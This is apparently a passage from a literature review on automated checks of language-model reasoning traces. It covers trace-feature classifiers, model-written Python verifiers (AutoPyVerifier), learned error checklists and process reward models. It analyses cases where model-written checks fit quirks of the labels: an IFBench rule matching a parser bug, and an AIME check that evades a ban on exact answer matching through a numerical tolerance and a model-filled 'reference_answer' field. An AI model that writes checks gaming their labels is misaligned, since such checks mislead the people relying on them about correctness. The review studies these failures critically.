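### Ranking attempts at the same question

The best reply to the difficulty objection comes from ReasonOps, the study in which Lee and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Their method starts with the first three words of each sentence, such as "wait let me". It keeps openings that use common words and occur in at least 100 traces and on at least three benchmarks. A clustering algorithm sorted the 5,464 openings that remained into seven types, without using any correctness labels:

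- initiating ("let me check")
- qualifying ("but the problem")
- grounding ("the question is")
- inferring ("so the answer")
- hypothesising ("alternatively perhaps")
- backtracking ("wait no")
- constraining ("so we need")

Three language models, given descriptions of the types, assigned 70 to 76% of held-out passages to the right one. Guessing would have got 14%.

Lee and colleagues then trained two classifiers. One combines 400 decision trees and uses the frequencies of types, the transitions between them and the words of the openings. The other is a small neural network that uses only the sequence of types. The table gives their within-problem AUROCs after training on all six benchmarks, alongside two simple counts.

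| Benchmark | Trace length | Count of "wait" | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.779 | 0.801 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.426 | 0.591 | 0.754 | 0.727 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.591 | 0.602 | 0.682 | 0.691 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 0.587 | 0.633 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.559 | 0.501 | 0.618 | 0.645 |
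| MATH-500 | 0.407 | 0.483 | 0.597 | 0.612 |

Both classifiers beat length on every benchmark, so they measure more than how much a model writes. But a person can't follow either one as a rule, since one has 8,117 inputs and the other about 800,000 parameters. Counting "wait" is the most readable alternative. It reached about 0.60 overall, compared with 0.70 for the classifiers, though it came close to matching them on MMLU-Pro.

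The simple counts also point to errors in different directions on different data. On LiveCodeBench, a length rule scored 0.426 when trained on all the benchmarks but 0.574 when trained on that benchmark alone. These scores are equally far below and above 0.5, so length points to errors in one direction on programming problems and in the other across the pooled data. A fixed sign like TRACT's would be wrong for one of them.

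A word like "wait" rarely means that a model has changed its approach. On GPQA, a language-model judge classified 85% of backtracking passages as rechecks of a single fact or calculation, and 1.6% as a change of strategy. Many of those rechecks presumably confirm something that was right, which would limit how well counting such words can tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

The ReasonOps classifiers may partly be recognising the stronger of the twelve models. This could help explain why ReasonOps did well on programming while Chi's features failed. Models differ a lot in programming ability, so knowing which model wrote a trace helps predict whether the trace is correct, but Chi used only one model. The two studies also used different features, so this is only one possible explanation. Either way, Chi's title is too strong, although Chi accepts that other text-based methods might work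 for code.

### Right and wrong traces from one model

In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) come closer to separating errors from style. They gave models logical formulas and asked whether any choice of true and false values would satisfy every clause. A solver supplied the correct verdicts, and a "satisfiable" answer counted as correct only if the model gave values that satisfied the formula. They then used text patterns to assign each sentence a role, such as planning, verification or backtracking.

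Sourav and Balwani's main comparison pairs 105 wrong traces from Llama3-8B with correct traces from Qwen3-14B on the same formula and prompt. The wrong traces were less than half as long, had a larger share of verification sentences and repeated the same patterns of roles more often. They call this "premature verification collapse". When they compared correct and wrong traces from the same model, these differences mostly disappeared. The table gives the average for wrong traces minus the average for correct ones.

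| Feature | Llama 8B wrong, Qwen 14B correct | Llama 8B wrong, Llama 70B correct | Llama 8B only | Llama 70B only | OLMo 13B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | −4,643 | +1,270 | +241 | +62 | −212 |
| Share of verification | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Repetition of role patterns | +0.11 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Variety in the next role | −0.27 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
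| Share of backtracking | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

Sourav and Balwani describe more repetition and less variety as the robust sign of failure. But within each of the three models, wrong traces were slightly less repetitive than correct ones, so much of the "collapse" seems to be a difference between how Llama and Qwen write. Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that the effects depend on the model, and warn against treating the pattern as universal.

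Backtracking was the only feature that was consistently higher in wrong traces. For Llama3-8B, an average wrong trace had about 1.6 backtracking sentences and an average correct one had 0.8, out of roughly 41 sentences in each. Even if it is real, a difference this small may be of little use for judging a single trace.

They also built an early-warning score from these features. It flagged 80% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the answer, typically 23 sentences ahead, but only 36% of Llama3-70B's. Sourav and Balwani agree that the false-positive rate is missing, and without it, readers can't tell from either figure how well the score separates wrong traces from correct ones.

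For formulas with no solution, the comparison is between traces where the model wrongly says there is a solution and traces where it correctly says there is none, so a check can again identify the error just by recognising the answer. With answer-related features removed, AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.91 for three models, but it fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 when only the sentences before the answer were used. Sourav and Balwani take the higher figures as evidence about how the models organised their reasoning, but the drop suggests that the signal comes mostly from text where a model states or defends its conclusion.

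Llama3-70B then redid such formulas. When it was prompted to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions, its accuracy rose from 13% to 85%. With a plain request to try again, it was 10%. However, the first prompt also included a note that the formula may have no solution, and every formula in the test had none. Testing the prompt on formulas that do have solutions would show whether the model reasoned better or just became more likely to answer "unsatisfiable".

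None of these studies reports an AUROC for text features alone on attempts by the same model at the same question. Lee and colleagues could calculate one from their existing data, since each of their twelve models attempted each question up to five times. I expect it to be somewhat below 0.70, given how much the effects shrank in Sourav and Balwani's same-model comparisons.

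## Checks written by a language model from labelled examples

In the studies of wording and structure, people chose the features and often decided whether each one counted for or against correctness. A language model can make these choices instead. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's AutoPyVerifier, a model writes short Python programs and revises them against labelled outputs. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Sanders, Weir and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a checklist of errors in plain English, and another model call applies it to new traces. A person can read the programs and the checklist, but they only partly explain how either method produces its verdicts.

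### How AutoPyVerifier searches

The system starts from model outputs, each with its question and a label of 1 or 0. On competition maths, the label records whether the final answer is right, so the search learns to predict that rather than whether the reasoning trace is valid.

Each check is a Python function that takes the question, the output and a set of context fields, and returns true or false. The fields hold information such as the final answer or the equations in the trace. A separate language-model call, the context extractor, reads the question and the output and fills in the fields the checks need. By default an output must pass every check, though the model may write a different aggregation rule.

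The search then runs as follows.

1. A language model reads the task description and labelled examples and writes up to three starting sets of checks. Its instructions forbid it to hard-code labels, rely on exact matches with the right answer, or run other code.
2. The system scores each set on the labelled outputs and stores it as a node in a graph, with arrows from each set to its revisions. It picks the node with the highest acquisition value.
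3. A "critic" call sees the code of that set, its error statistics, and ten random examples each of wrong outputs that it accepted and correct outputs that it rejected. The critic names the loopholes, the checks that are too strict, the redundant checks and any missing fields, and suggests edits.
4. A "modifier" call receives the code, the diagnosis and the same examples, and writes up to three revised sets. These join the graph.
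5. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set with the best F1 score. If scores are close, it prefers the smaller set.

The acquisition value is

F1 + α × √(log(1 + T) ÷ (1 + t)) − β × (number of checks) + γ × feasibility

T is the number of times the search has expanded any node, and t is the number of times it has expanded this one, so the square root favours neglected sets. Feasibility is 1 if the set judges more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the wrong ones correctly, and 0 otherwise. (In the README for their code, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe feasibility a little differently, as a minimum precision for acceptances and for rejections.)

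Suppose all three weights are 0.1 and T is 10. A feasible set with an F1 of 0.60, three checks and four earlier expansions has a value of 0.60 + 0.07 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.47. An infeasible set with an F1 of 0.55, two checks and no earlier expansions has a value of 0.55 + 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.50. The search therefore expands the second set, even though its F1 is lower and it isn't feasible.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for the size penalty. Even at 0.1, an extra check has to add ten points of F1 to offset the penalty, and at 1.0 no gain in F1 could justify one. But the penalty counts functions, not rules, and a function can be any length. In the best set for one benchmark, a single function contains 32 numbered rules. The reported size of one to six functions is therefore a poor guide to how much a person would have to read.

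### Scores on the outputs used in the search

The test used four benchmarks: AIME (competition maths), LiveCodeBench (programming), ComplexFuncBench (multi-step tool calls, such as searching for flights and hotels) and IFBench (following instructions, such as writing an exact number of words). GPT-4.1 wrote all the outputs. Five other models each served as the engine, the model that writes, criticises and revises the checks. The table gives F1 for each engine's starting and final sets of checks. The last two rows are calculated for comparison.

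| Engine | AIME | LiveCodeBench | ComplexFuncBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8 → 80.1 | 47.4 → 79.6 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 28.5 → 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.6 → 73.8 | 43.7 → 56.8 | 27.7 → 62.4 | 25.7 → 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 → 62.5 | 38.6 → 64.0 | 55.6 → 96.4 | 29.4 → 81.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 38.8 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 49.9 | 47.9 → 84.9 | 41.1 → 51.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.8 → 73.1 | 37.8 → 37.8 | 27.7 → 54.0 | 39.5 → 59.1 |
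| *Reject everything* | 38.8 | 37.9 | 27.7 | 39.5 |
| *Accept everything* | 26.8 | 28.1 | 38.1 | 25.7 |

Three of the five engines start with a macro-F1 of 38.8% on AIME, the same score as a rule that rejects every output. GPT-4.1 got 36.7% of those problems right, so that rule is correct 63.3% of the time. The earlier formula for constant verdicts then gives a macro-F1 of 0.633 ÷ 1.633, or 38.8%.

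The same calculation matches starting scores on the other benchmarks. Nine of the 20 are within 0.1 of the score for a constant verdict, eight for rejecting everything and one for accepting everything. That these sets gave constant verdicts is an inference, because the paper doesn't say which kind of F1 it uses, but the pattern would be hard to explain otherwise. Under the ordinary F1 for correct outputs, rejecting everything would score zero, and accepting everything would score 53.7 on AIME.

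The inference is weaker for some individual sets. GPT-5.4's published starting code for AIME requires a readable final answer that also appears elsewhere near the end of the text. That rule doesn't obviously reject all 60 outputs, and the starting set scored 50.1 on a second model's outputs, so its verdicts on those outputs were probably mixed. A set with mixed verdicts can also reach 38.8 by chance, but it seems unlikely that three engines did so.

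The largest gain is GPT-5.4's 55 points on ComplexFuncBench, but a large part of it comes from how bad the starting set was. That set scored 30.1, below the 38.1 for accepting everything and well below a coin toss, which would score about 49 on any of these benchmarks. The final score of 85.1 is still high, 47 points above accepting everything and 36 above a coin toss, so the search did find something that matched the labels.

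Some of the smaller gains disappear. GPT-5.4 mini's score on IFBench rises from 25.7 to 39.5, exactly as it would if its set of checks went from accepting every output to rejecting every output. Claude Haiku 4.5's set for LiveCodeBench apparently rejects every output both at the start and at the end. Six of the 20 final scores are below 52, which is close to a coin toss or worse. All of these scores are also inflated because they were measured on the labelled outputs that guided the search (only 60 of them for AIME). The section after next estimates by how much.

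A common fault in checks written by language models is that they reject every solution. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote checks for 222 agent tasks without seeing any labelled examples. Every model's checks were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. In the records the team analysed, between 87.9% and 96.0% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from checks that rejected every solution to their task.

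On one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a check with a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so the check rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had tested the check on its own solution, but that solution didn't use the query, and the test didn't show that any complete, correct solution would pass. GPT-6 Astra was still the best of the 19 models in the main comparison. On average, its checks flagged 94.6% of wrong solutions and 32.6% of correct ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.9.

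Yin and colleagues score a check by adding its two rates of correct verdicts and subtracting 100, so a check that always gives the same verdict scores zero and a perfect check scores 100. The starting sets that reject everything would have scored zero on this scale, and readers would have noticed them at once.

### Transfer to a second model's outputs

To test whether the checks had learned GPT-4.1's habits, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied them unchanged to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

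| Engine | AIME | LiveCodeBench | ComplexFuncBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1 → 74.8 | 43.9 → 78.7 | 49.7 → 49.7 | 25.1 → 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.1 → 73.3 | 47.7 → 53.9 | 49.7 → 46.1 | 22.4 → 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 → 77.3 | 41.2 → 58.8 | 23.7 → 74.3 | 25.1 → 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41.2 → 91.6 | 41.2 → 58.8 | 49.7 → 55.3 | 33.5 → 41.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.1 → 53.3 | 41.2 → 41.2 | 49.7 → 49.7 | 41.5 → 63.1 |

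Two of the best sets of checks scored nearly as well on Flash-Lite's answers. GPT-5.4's set for LiveCodeBench went from 79.6 to 78.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's set for IFBench went from 81.5 to 79.5. This is decent evidence that those checks don't depend on GPT-4.1's style. It is weaker evidence that they would work on new questions, because Flash-Lite answered the same questions that the search had used, and a rule that fits a quirk of one question would still fit it here.

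We can learn almost nothing from the ComplexFuncBench column. The score 49.7 appears six times in it, which fits a set that rejects everything when only about 3 of the 240 outputs are right (again an inference from the arithmetic). If a set accepted one of those three and rejected the other 239 outputs, its macro-F1 would be 74.8, which is 25 points higher because of a single verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 50.6 points may therefore come from only a few outputs. GPT-5.4's set, which scored 85.1 on GPT-4.1's outputs, seems to have rejected all of Flash-Lite's. Nearly all of those rejections would be right, but they can't show whether the set would accept a correct output from Flash-Lite.

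On AIME, the set of checks for Gemini 3.1 Flash unexpectedly scored higher on unseen outputs (91.6) than on the outputs that guided the search (51.5). The paper doesn't explain why. Flash-Lite's mistakes may be easier to spot, or the context extractor may have filled in the fields differently.

### The best AIME checks, line by line

GPT-5.4's final AIME set, which scored 80.1, consists of three checks. All three must pass.

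The first is called `reference_supported_final_answer`. It takes three fields: the output's text, its final answer and a "reference_answer". If the reference answer or the final answer is missing, the check fails. Otherwise it tries to convert both to numbers and passes if they differ by no more than a millionth. If it can't convert them, it cleans up both strings and compares them.

The second check collects the answers stated in the output by looking for boxed expressions and phrases such as "the answer is". It fails if it finds none, or if the last six include two different values.

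The third check looks for signs of floundering. It fails an output that is empty, contains "already tried" at least five times, or contains the word "try" at least twelve times. It also fails an output that contains "let's try" but never states an answer.

The first check compares the final answer with a key, and the second and third are surface features like those in the previous section. None of them tests a step of the mathematics. GPT-5.4's starting set already included the comparison with the key, but the set's aggregation rule ignored the result. The final set requires a match, which could account for much of the gain from 38.8 to 80.1.

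So the source of the reference answer matters a great deal. The context extractor's prompt contains the task description, the question, the output, the list of fields to fill and the descriptions of the checks, but has no slot for an answer key. It instructs the model to take its evidence from the question and the output where possible, and to enter "null" for any field it can't fill reliably. The input format in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's README has no field for a key either. Each example can include optional metadata, which could contain a key, but the README doesn't specify whether metadata reaches the checks.

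If the extractor had always entered "null", the first check would have failed every output and the set would have scored 38.8. Something other than "null" must have filled the field, and there are three plausible candidates.

- The real key, by way of the metadata. The first check would then nearly reproduce the labels, since the labels also come from matching final answers.
- GPT-5.4's own answer, worked out while it was filling in the form. The check would then compare GPT-4.1's answer with that of a stronger model.
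- The final answer from the output itself. The check would then compare that answer with itself and pass.

The score helps a little in choosing between these. If the measure is macro-F1 and 22 of the 60 outputs are right, no set that rejects all the wrong outputs can score 80.1. Accepting 13 of the 22 right ones would give 81.8, and accepting 12 would give 79.5. The closest fit is a set that accepts 16 right outputs and 5 wrong ones. A comparison with the true key should have rejected those five, unless the extractor misreported GPT-4.1's answers. So the field probably didn't always hold the true key. GPT-5.4 most likely filled it in itself, sometimes by solving the problem and sometimes by copying the answer it was shown. Logs of the filled fields would confirm or rule this out.

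In that case, the result would depend mostly on what the extractor enters rather than on the code, as the duck-egg problem from earlier shows. Janet should earn 18 dollars, but the trace gets 82. If the extractor solves the problem and enters 18, the code compares the two numbers and fails the trace. If the extractor copies 82, the same code passes it. The invalid trace for the pen problem, 20 ÷ 4 = 5; 5 + 3 = 8, would pass even with a perfect key because its answer is right.

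This also fits poorly with the model's instructions not to rely on exact matching with the right answer. The AIME set gets around that instruction by allowing a tiny numerical tolerance.

### Checks for the other benchmarks

Other sets of checks rely more on their code. In GPT-5.4's LiveCodeBench set, several checks need only the text. They test whether the output contains code, breaks off halfway through a statement, defines the function that the task names, or contains doubtful remarks such as "maybe". But another check uses the number of sample tests the program passed. The instructions for the checks ban running code, so this number also comes from the context fields. If a language model supplied the number, it is a guess about what the program would do.

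In Gemini 3.1 Pro's set for ComplexFuncBench, which scored 96.4, the fields matter much less. The checks can read the conversation directly. They require the run to end with a message to the user, and they reject phrases such as "unable to book" and final messages that come straight after a failed tool call. They also use a table to match words in the request to tool calls, so a request to find a hotel requires a successful hotel search. A person could follow these rules and predict the verdict. But the table covers only which tools the model called, not the dates or places it gave them, so a search for the wrong weekend would pass as long as the tool returned no error.

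Gemini 3.1 Pro's set of checks for IFBench is simple code. It finds instructions such as "exactly 50 words" in the question and counts the words. One rule rejects bullet points that begin with bold text because, according to a comment in the code, the benchmark's own parser fails on them. The instruction to the writer contains nothing about bold text. The search produced a rule that matches a quirk of the program that made the labels, which improves the score but makes the check worse at judging whether the output followed the instruction.

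Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had GPT-5.4 sort the starting and final checks into seven categories to see which kinds the search favours. They estimate from manual inspection that it sorted about 90% correctly. Checks on format and structure were the most common at the start and became more common. Checks for the presence of required items became rarer, while checks for consistency within the output and rough tests of logical correctness increased. They read this as a move towards deeper checks. That fairly describes part of the change, but the AIME comparison with a reference answer could easily also count as a test of correctness. They also gave the best sets of checks to GPT-4.1 as tools, which improved accuracy, as a later section discusses.

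### A checklist learned from wrong traces

Sanders and colleagues learn only a list of things to look for, which a language model then uses to make the final judgement. They start from wrong traces and use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, for every step.

First the model compresses each trace into a summary of the steps that affected the answer, which removes dead ends. It then reads the summary alongside the question and the correct solution, and proposes errors that could explain the wrong answer. Each error becomes a checklist item with a description of under 25 words, a keyword, and details of how to recognise the error in another trace. In some subjects, a further model call merges related keywords. The finished checklists, called rubrics, have 234 items for coding, 250 for maths and 296 for chemical engineering.

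To judge a new trace, the model first compresses it and picks the keywords that seem relevant. It then receives all the items under those keywords and decides which apply. If any item applies, the method flags the trace as wrong.

Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the coding traces while working on SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs with unit tests. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the maths and chemical engineering traces, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the solutions, labelled their final answers. Sanders and colleagues kept about a fifth of the problems for testing. The baseline is a plain prompt that asks the same model whether the trace leads to a correct answer. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and test set sizes.

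| Subject | Wrong traces flagged, plain prompt | Wrong traces flagged, checklist | Correct traces flagged, plain prompt | Correct traces flagged, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 of 41 | 26 of 41 | 0 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| Maths | 5 of 31 | 19 of 31 | 8 of 93 | 41 of 93 |
| Chemical engineering | 80 of 103 | 85 of 103 | 23 of 55 | 22 of 55 |

With the checklist, balanced accuracy rose from 56% to 68% in coding, from 54% to 59% in maths and from 68% to 71% in chemical engineering. But much of the checklist's effect is to make the judge flag more traces. In maths, only 32% of flags were right with the checklist, compared with 38% with the plain prompt, and the likelihood ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Chemical engineering is the only subject where the judge both caught more wrong traces (five more) and raised fewer false alarms (one fewer).

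Coding has the largest gain, but from only 73 test traces, and the gain did not hold with another model. When Qwen3-235B wrote and applied the checklists, balanced accuracy fell from 63% to 54% in coding, though it rose by two points in maths and seven in chemical engineering. A checklist for philosophy and psychology questions made no real difference. The safest reading is that an error list can make a lenient judge stricter and modestly improve its ability to separate wrong traces from correct ones.

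The most informative test is on the training traces. Every checklist item came from a wrong trace in this set, so the relevant error should nearly always be on the list. Yet the judge flagged only 44% of the wrong coding traces, 43% of the maths ones and 66% of the chemical engineering ones. Sanders and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge doesn't make the best use of the list, which seems right. The list may also contain mistakes, because a model that is told an answer is wrong can blame the wrong step, in which case the judge may have nothing to find.

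Two variations point to the same weakness. Without compression, the coding judge flagged 95% of wrong traces and about 97% of correct ones, so it was no longer telling them apart. Some traces were also too long for the model and had to be cut. Balanced accuracy fell in every subject when the judge was asked to confirm each item before flagging a trace, a step that should have removed false alarms. In maths it fell to 46%, slightly worse than chance.

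Sanders and colleagues also used the checklist, which needed only 200 wrong traces, as a training reward for a small model, Qwen3-4B, with Amazon's Nova Lite as the judge. Accuracy on maths problems reached 15.2% with the checklist, 10.5% with a plain judge's reward and 16.1% with a reward based on the true answers. All three scores are somewhat optimistic because each is the best reached on the validation problems at any point in training. On the software bugs, the model scored 2.5% with the checklist and 0% with the plain judge, a difference of two problems out of 80.

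### What a person can verify

Anyone can read a checklist item and decide whether it describes a real error, but they can't see how the judge decided that the item applied to a particular trace. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured how far a judge's use of an item can differ from the item as written. A judge model and native speakers of eleven languages judged whether the same wrong solutions showed one named failure, in which the solving model notices a necessary detail and later drops or misuses it.

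The judge and the speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932, but their kappa on the named failure was 0.093. Two people working independently reached a kappa of 0.659 on the named failure in cases where both gave a definite verdict, so the category was clear enough for humans to use. When Beesetty then gave the same judge the exact instructions the people had received, its agreement with the second group of people rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

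It is encouraging that better wording fixed most of the problem. But the original definition was readable, and only the human labels revealed that the judge was applying it differently from everyone else.

Judges can do well on individual items. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge and two of the researchers agreed on 89.3% of 664 checklist items. But if disagreements were independent, a ten-item list would contain at least one about two-thirds of the time, and under a rule that flags a trace when any item applies, one mistaken item is enough to cause a false alarm. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that one judge's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, but this consistency doesn't establish accuracy, because a judge can misunderstand an item the same way every time. Comparing single verdicts with human ones is a better test, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably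 Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides 2,458 human verdicts for that purpose.

An advantage of code is that a person can verify how the rule was applied, as well as the rule itself, by rerunning the code on the same inputs. This verifies the whole verdict for the IFBench word counts, but only the comparison of two numbers for the AIME set. The step that needs judgement in the AIME set is done by a language model, which fills in a field whose name, "reference_answer", makes its content look like a fact. In this respect the AIME code may be harder to assess than a checklist, where it is obvious that a model is judging.

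Some systems openly combine code with language-model judgement. *ExecRubrics* (2026) turns written rubrics for long answers into scoring programs, and reports that the best of these programs beat the written rubrics on three benchmarks. It also warns that precise checks on wording suit open-ended tasks less well, since a good answer can take many forms. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) combines the verdicts of several model-written programs and sends uncertain cases to a language-model judge, so readers can at least tell which verdicts came from code.

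AutoPyVerifier could offer the same with a small change. If it saved the filled-in fields with each verdict and marked which ones a model had supplied, a person could verify the 60 AIME reference answers in an afternoon. Rescoring the set with the reference-answer field left empty would take even less time. Based on the code, every output would fail the first check, and the score would go back to 38.8.

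## Trained step graders and classifiers on model internals

Anyone who builds a readable check has to compare it with less readable alternatives: trained step graders (process reward models), language models prompted to act as judges, and classifiers that use the model's internal state. If one of these separates wrong traces from correct ones much better, the readable check needs some other advantage to be worth using.

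### How a grader learns to score steps

Developers usually build a step grader from an existing language model. They put a marker after each step and add a small layer that outputs the probability that the step is correct. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit a set of step labels. The grader scores every step in one pass through the trace, so it needs far less compute than a judge that writes out an analysis.

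A grader's starting model seems to matter as much as its training labels. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists ProcessBench scores for two 7-billion-parameter graders trained on PRM800K's human labels. The one built on Llemma scored 38.4, and the one built on Qwen2.5-Math scored 56.5.

Labels from re-running a model are noisy. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, use data in which a model finished each partial solution 16 times. If the true chance of success from some point is 50%, the observed share has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so one batch of runs might label a step 0.38 and the next 0.62. Ordinary graders treat that share as exact. Li and colleagues' grader predicts a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is higher when the estimate is firmer. The standard deviation is

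σ = √(μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

A step scored 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.18 if κ is 4, but only 0.04 if κ is 99. Li and colleagues used this standard deviation to mark down solutions with many uncertain steps when choosing among 16 solutions to each maths problem with pictures. Accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher on average than with an ordinary grader, depending on the underlying model. They don't claim a similar gain in finding wrong steps.

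Running the model more times would reduce the sampling noise, but no number of runs would stop these labels from rewarding the meaningless step 5 + 3 = 8 in the pen question, which is probably the bigger problem.

A faster labelling method has the same flaw. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) labels a step by how much it raises the log-probability that a model gives to the right answer, minus the average rise for some wrong answers. The model doesn't have to finish the solution, so labelling took 84% less time than re-running the model eight times per step. The resulting grader scored 58.8 on PRMBench, the benchmark of mostly planted errors, compared with 38.8 for one trained on labels from re-runs. But "5 + 3 = 8" makes 8 a more likely answer, so it would get a high label with this method too.

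Gadetsky and colleagues train a grader with no human labels and no answer key. They give a language model a trace with a plus after each sound step and a minus after the supposed first error, and record the probability the model assigns to those marks. The grader learns to propose error positions that make this probability high. Because the model scores several traces together, the score can also rise when every trace in the batch is marked with an error at the same position, so they added a correction. Their grader averages 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same 14-billion-parameter model scoring traces one at a time without this training.

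### From step scores to a first error

ProcessBench asks for the first wrong step, if there is one, and Gadetsky and colleagues derive it from the step scores. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the probabilities that each step is correct, then

P(first error at step j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

The probability that a trace has no error is the product of all its step scores, and the verdict is the most probable option. Suppose a grader scores the three steps of a trace for the pen question 0.95, 0.30 and 0.40.

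| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "4 × 3 = 12" | 1 − 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "20 − 12 = 7" | 0.95 × 0.70 | 0.67 |
| "So the change is 7 euros" | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.60 | 0.17 |
| None | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.40 | 0.11 |

Multiplying the step probabilities makes long traces less likely to pass. If a grader gave every step a 90% chance of being correct, it would reject any trace of 22 steps or more and flag the first step, because 0.9²² is less than 0.1. A grader for long traces therefore has to be very confident about ordinary steps.

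This formula also has no place for a model that corrects itself. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* adds one by giving each step two probabilities: that it breaks reasoning that was valid so far, and that it repairs reasoning that wasn't. The new chance that the reasoning is valid is

valid now = valid before × (1 − break) + invalid before × repair

Suppose the reasoning is 98% likely to be valid after the step "4 × 3 = 12". If the next step, "20 − 12 = 7", has a break probability of 0.9 and no chance of repairing an earlier error, that probability falls to about 10%. If "no, 20 − 12 = 8" then has a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.05, it recovers to about 90%. Modeling repairs helps little on ProcessBench, which tests only whether a grader can find the first error. Removing the repair term lowered the score there by just 1.3 points.

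Combining two kinds of label produced a bigger gain. The 4-billion-parameter grader scored 58.3 when trained only on a fifth of PRM800K's step labels, 56.2 when trained only on labels for whole solutions, and 65.8 when trained on both.

Zhang and colleagues deal with detours by giving their grader, GPRM, everything that follows the step it is grading, along with the question and the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them. GPRM writes an analysis of whether the step fits what came before, is used properly in later steps, helps answer the question and is sound in itself, then gives a verdict. In their tests, including what follows the step reduced the share of cases where the grader misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%.

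But the later steps usually include the final answer, and Yeadon and colleagues found that judges rely heavily on whether they believe the answer is right. A grader that reads those steps may do the same. It also can't assess a partial trace until a model has finished it.

### ProcessBench scores

These scores, which combine the share of first errors found with the share of sound solutions passed, are averages over the benchmark's four datasets.

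| Grader or judge | Parameters | Source of step labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 7 billion | Re-running a model | 31.5 |
| Llemma-PRM800K | 7 billion | People | 38.4 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | 14 billion | None | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM800K | 7 billion | People | 56.5 |
| Reasoning state propagation | 4 billion | People, plus labels for whole solutions | 65.8 |
| R-PRM | 7 billion | Another model's judgements | 70.4 |
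| GPRM | 4 billion | Planted errors analysed by a stronger model, then PRM800K | 74.3 |
| GPRM | 14 billion | As above | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 72 billion | None | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Undisclosed | None | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview as judge | 32 billion | None | 71.5 |
| o1-mini as judge | Undisclosed | None | 87.9 |

Zhang and colleagues claim a lead of 5.4 points over strong baselines on ProcessBench, based on comparing their larger GPRM grader with R-PRM. Their table also includes GenPRM, a 7-billion-parameter grader from 2025 that scored 74.3, so the lead over the best rival of its type is 1.5 points. GPRM is also oddly weak on the easiest problems. The 14-billion-parameter version finds the first error in 62.3% of flawed grade-school solutions, compared with 72.0% for R-PRM.

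The best score in the table, 87.9, belongs to o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that only read the solutions. Frontier models have improved a lot since then, so I expect several of them would beat that score today, though some may have seen this public benchmark in training. A high score here doesn't guarantee good judgement elsewhere, and the judges in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study did poorly without the answer key.

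A grader with good scores can still raise many false alarms when few solutions are flawed. On Omni-MATH, the larger GPRM identifies the step with the error in 72.5% of flawed solutions and accepts 78.3% of sound ones. If 5% of a model's solutions were flawed, only 15 to 20% of the solutions GPRM flagged would be flawed. The exact share depends on how often GPRM rejects a flawed solution but points to a different step. With o1-mini as the grader, the share would be 32 to 39%.

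On the benchmark's grade-school problems, o1-mini rejected at least 88.9% of the flawed solutions, about the same share as VeryTrace, the partly formal check described earlier. But o1-mini rejected only 2.1% of the sound solutions, while VeryTrace rejected 11.4%. If 5% of solutions were flawed, about 70% of o1-mini's rejections would be correct, compared with 29% of VeryTrace's.

ProcessBench scores are less informative about how well a grader chooses among attempts at the same question. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten graders, including their own, each pick one of eight solutions to a problem. The graders' average accuracies all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, while a perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%. Math-Shepherd and the Qwen2.5-Math grader trained on PRM800K both reached 60.4%, although their ProcessBench scores are 25 points apart.

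### Important steps are hard to spot

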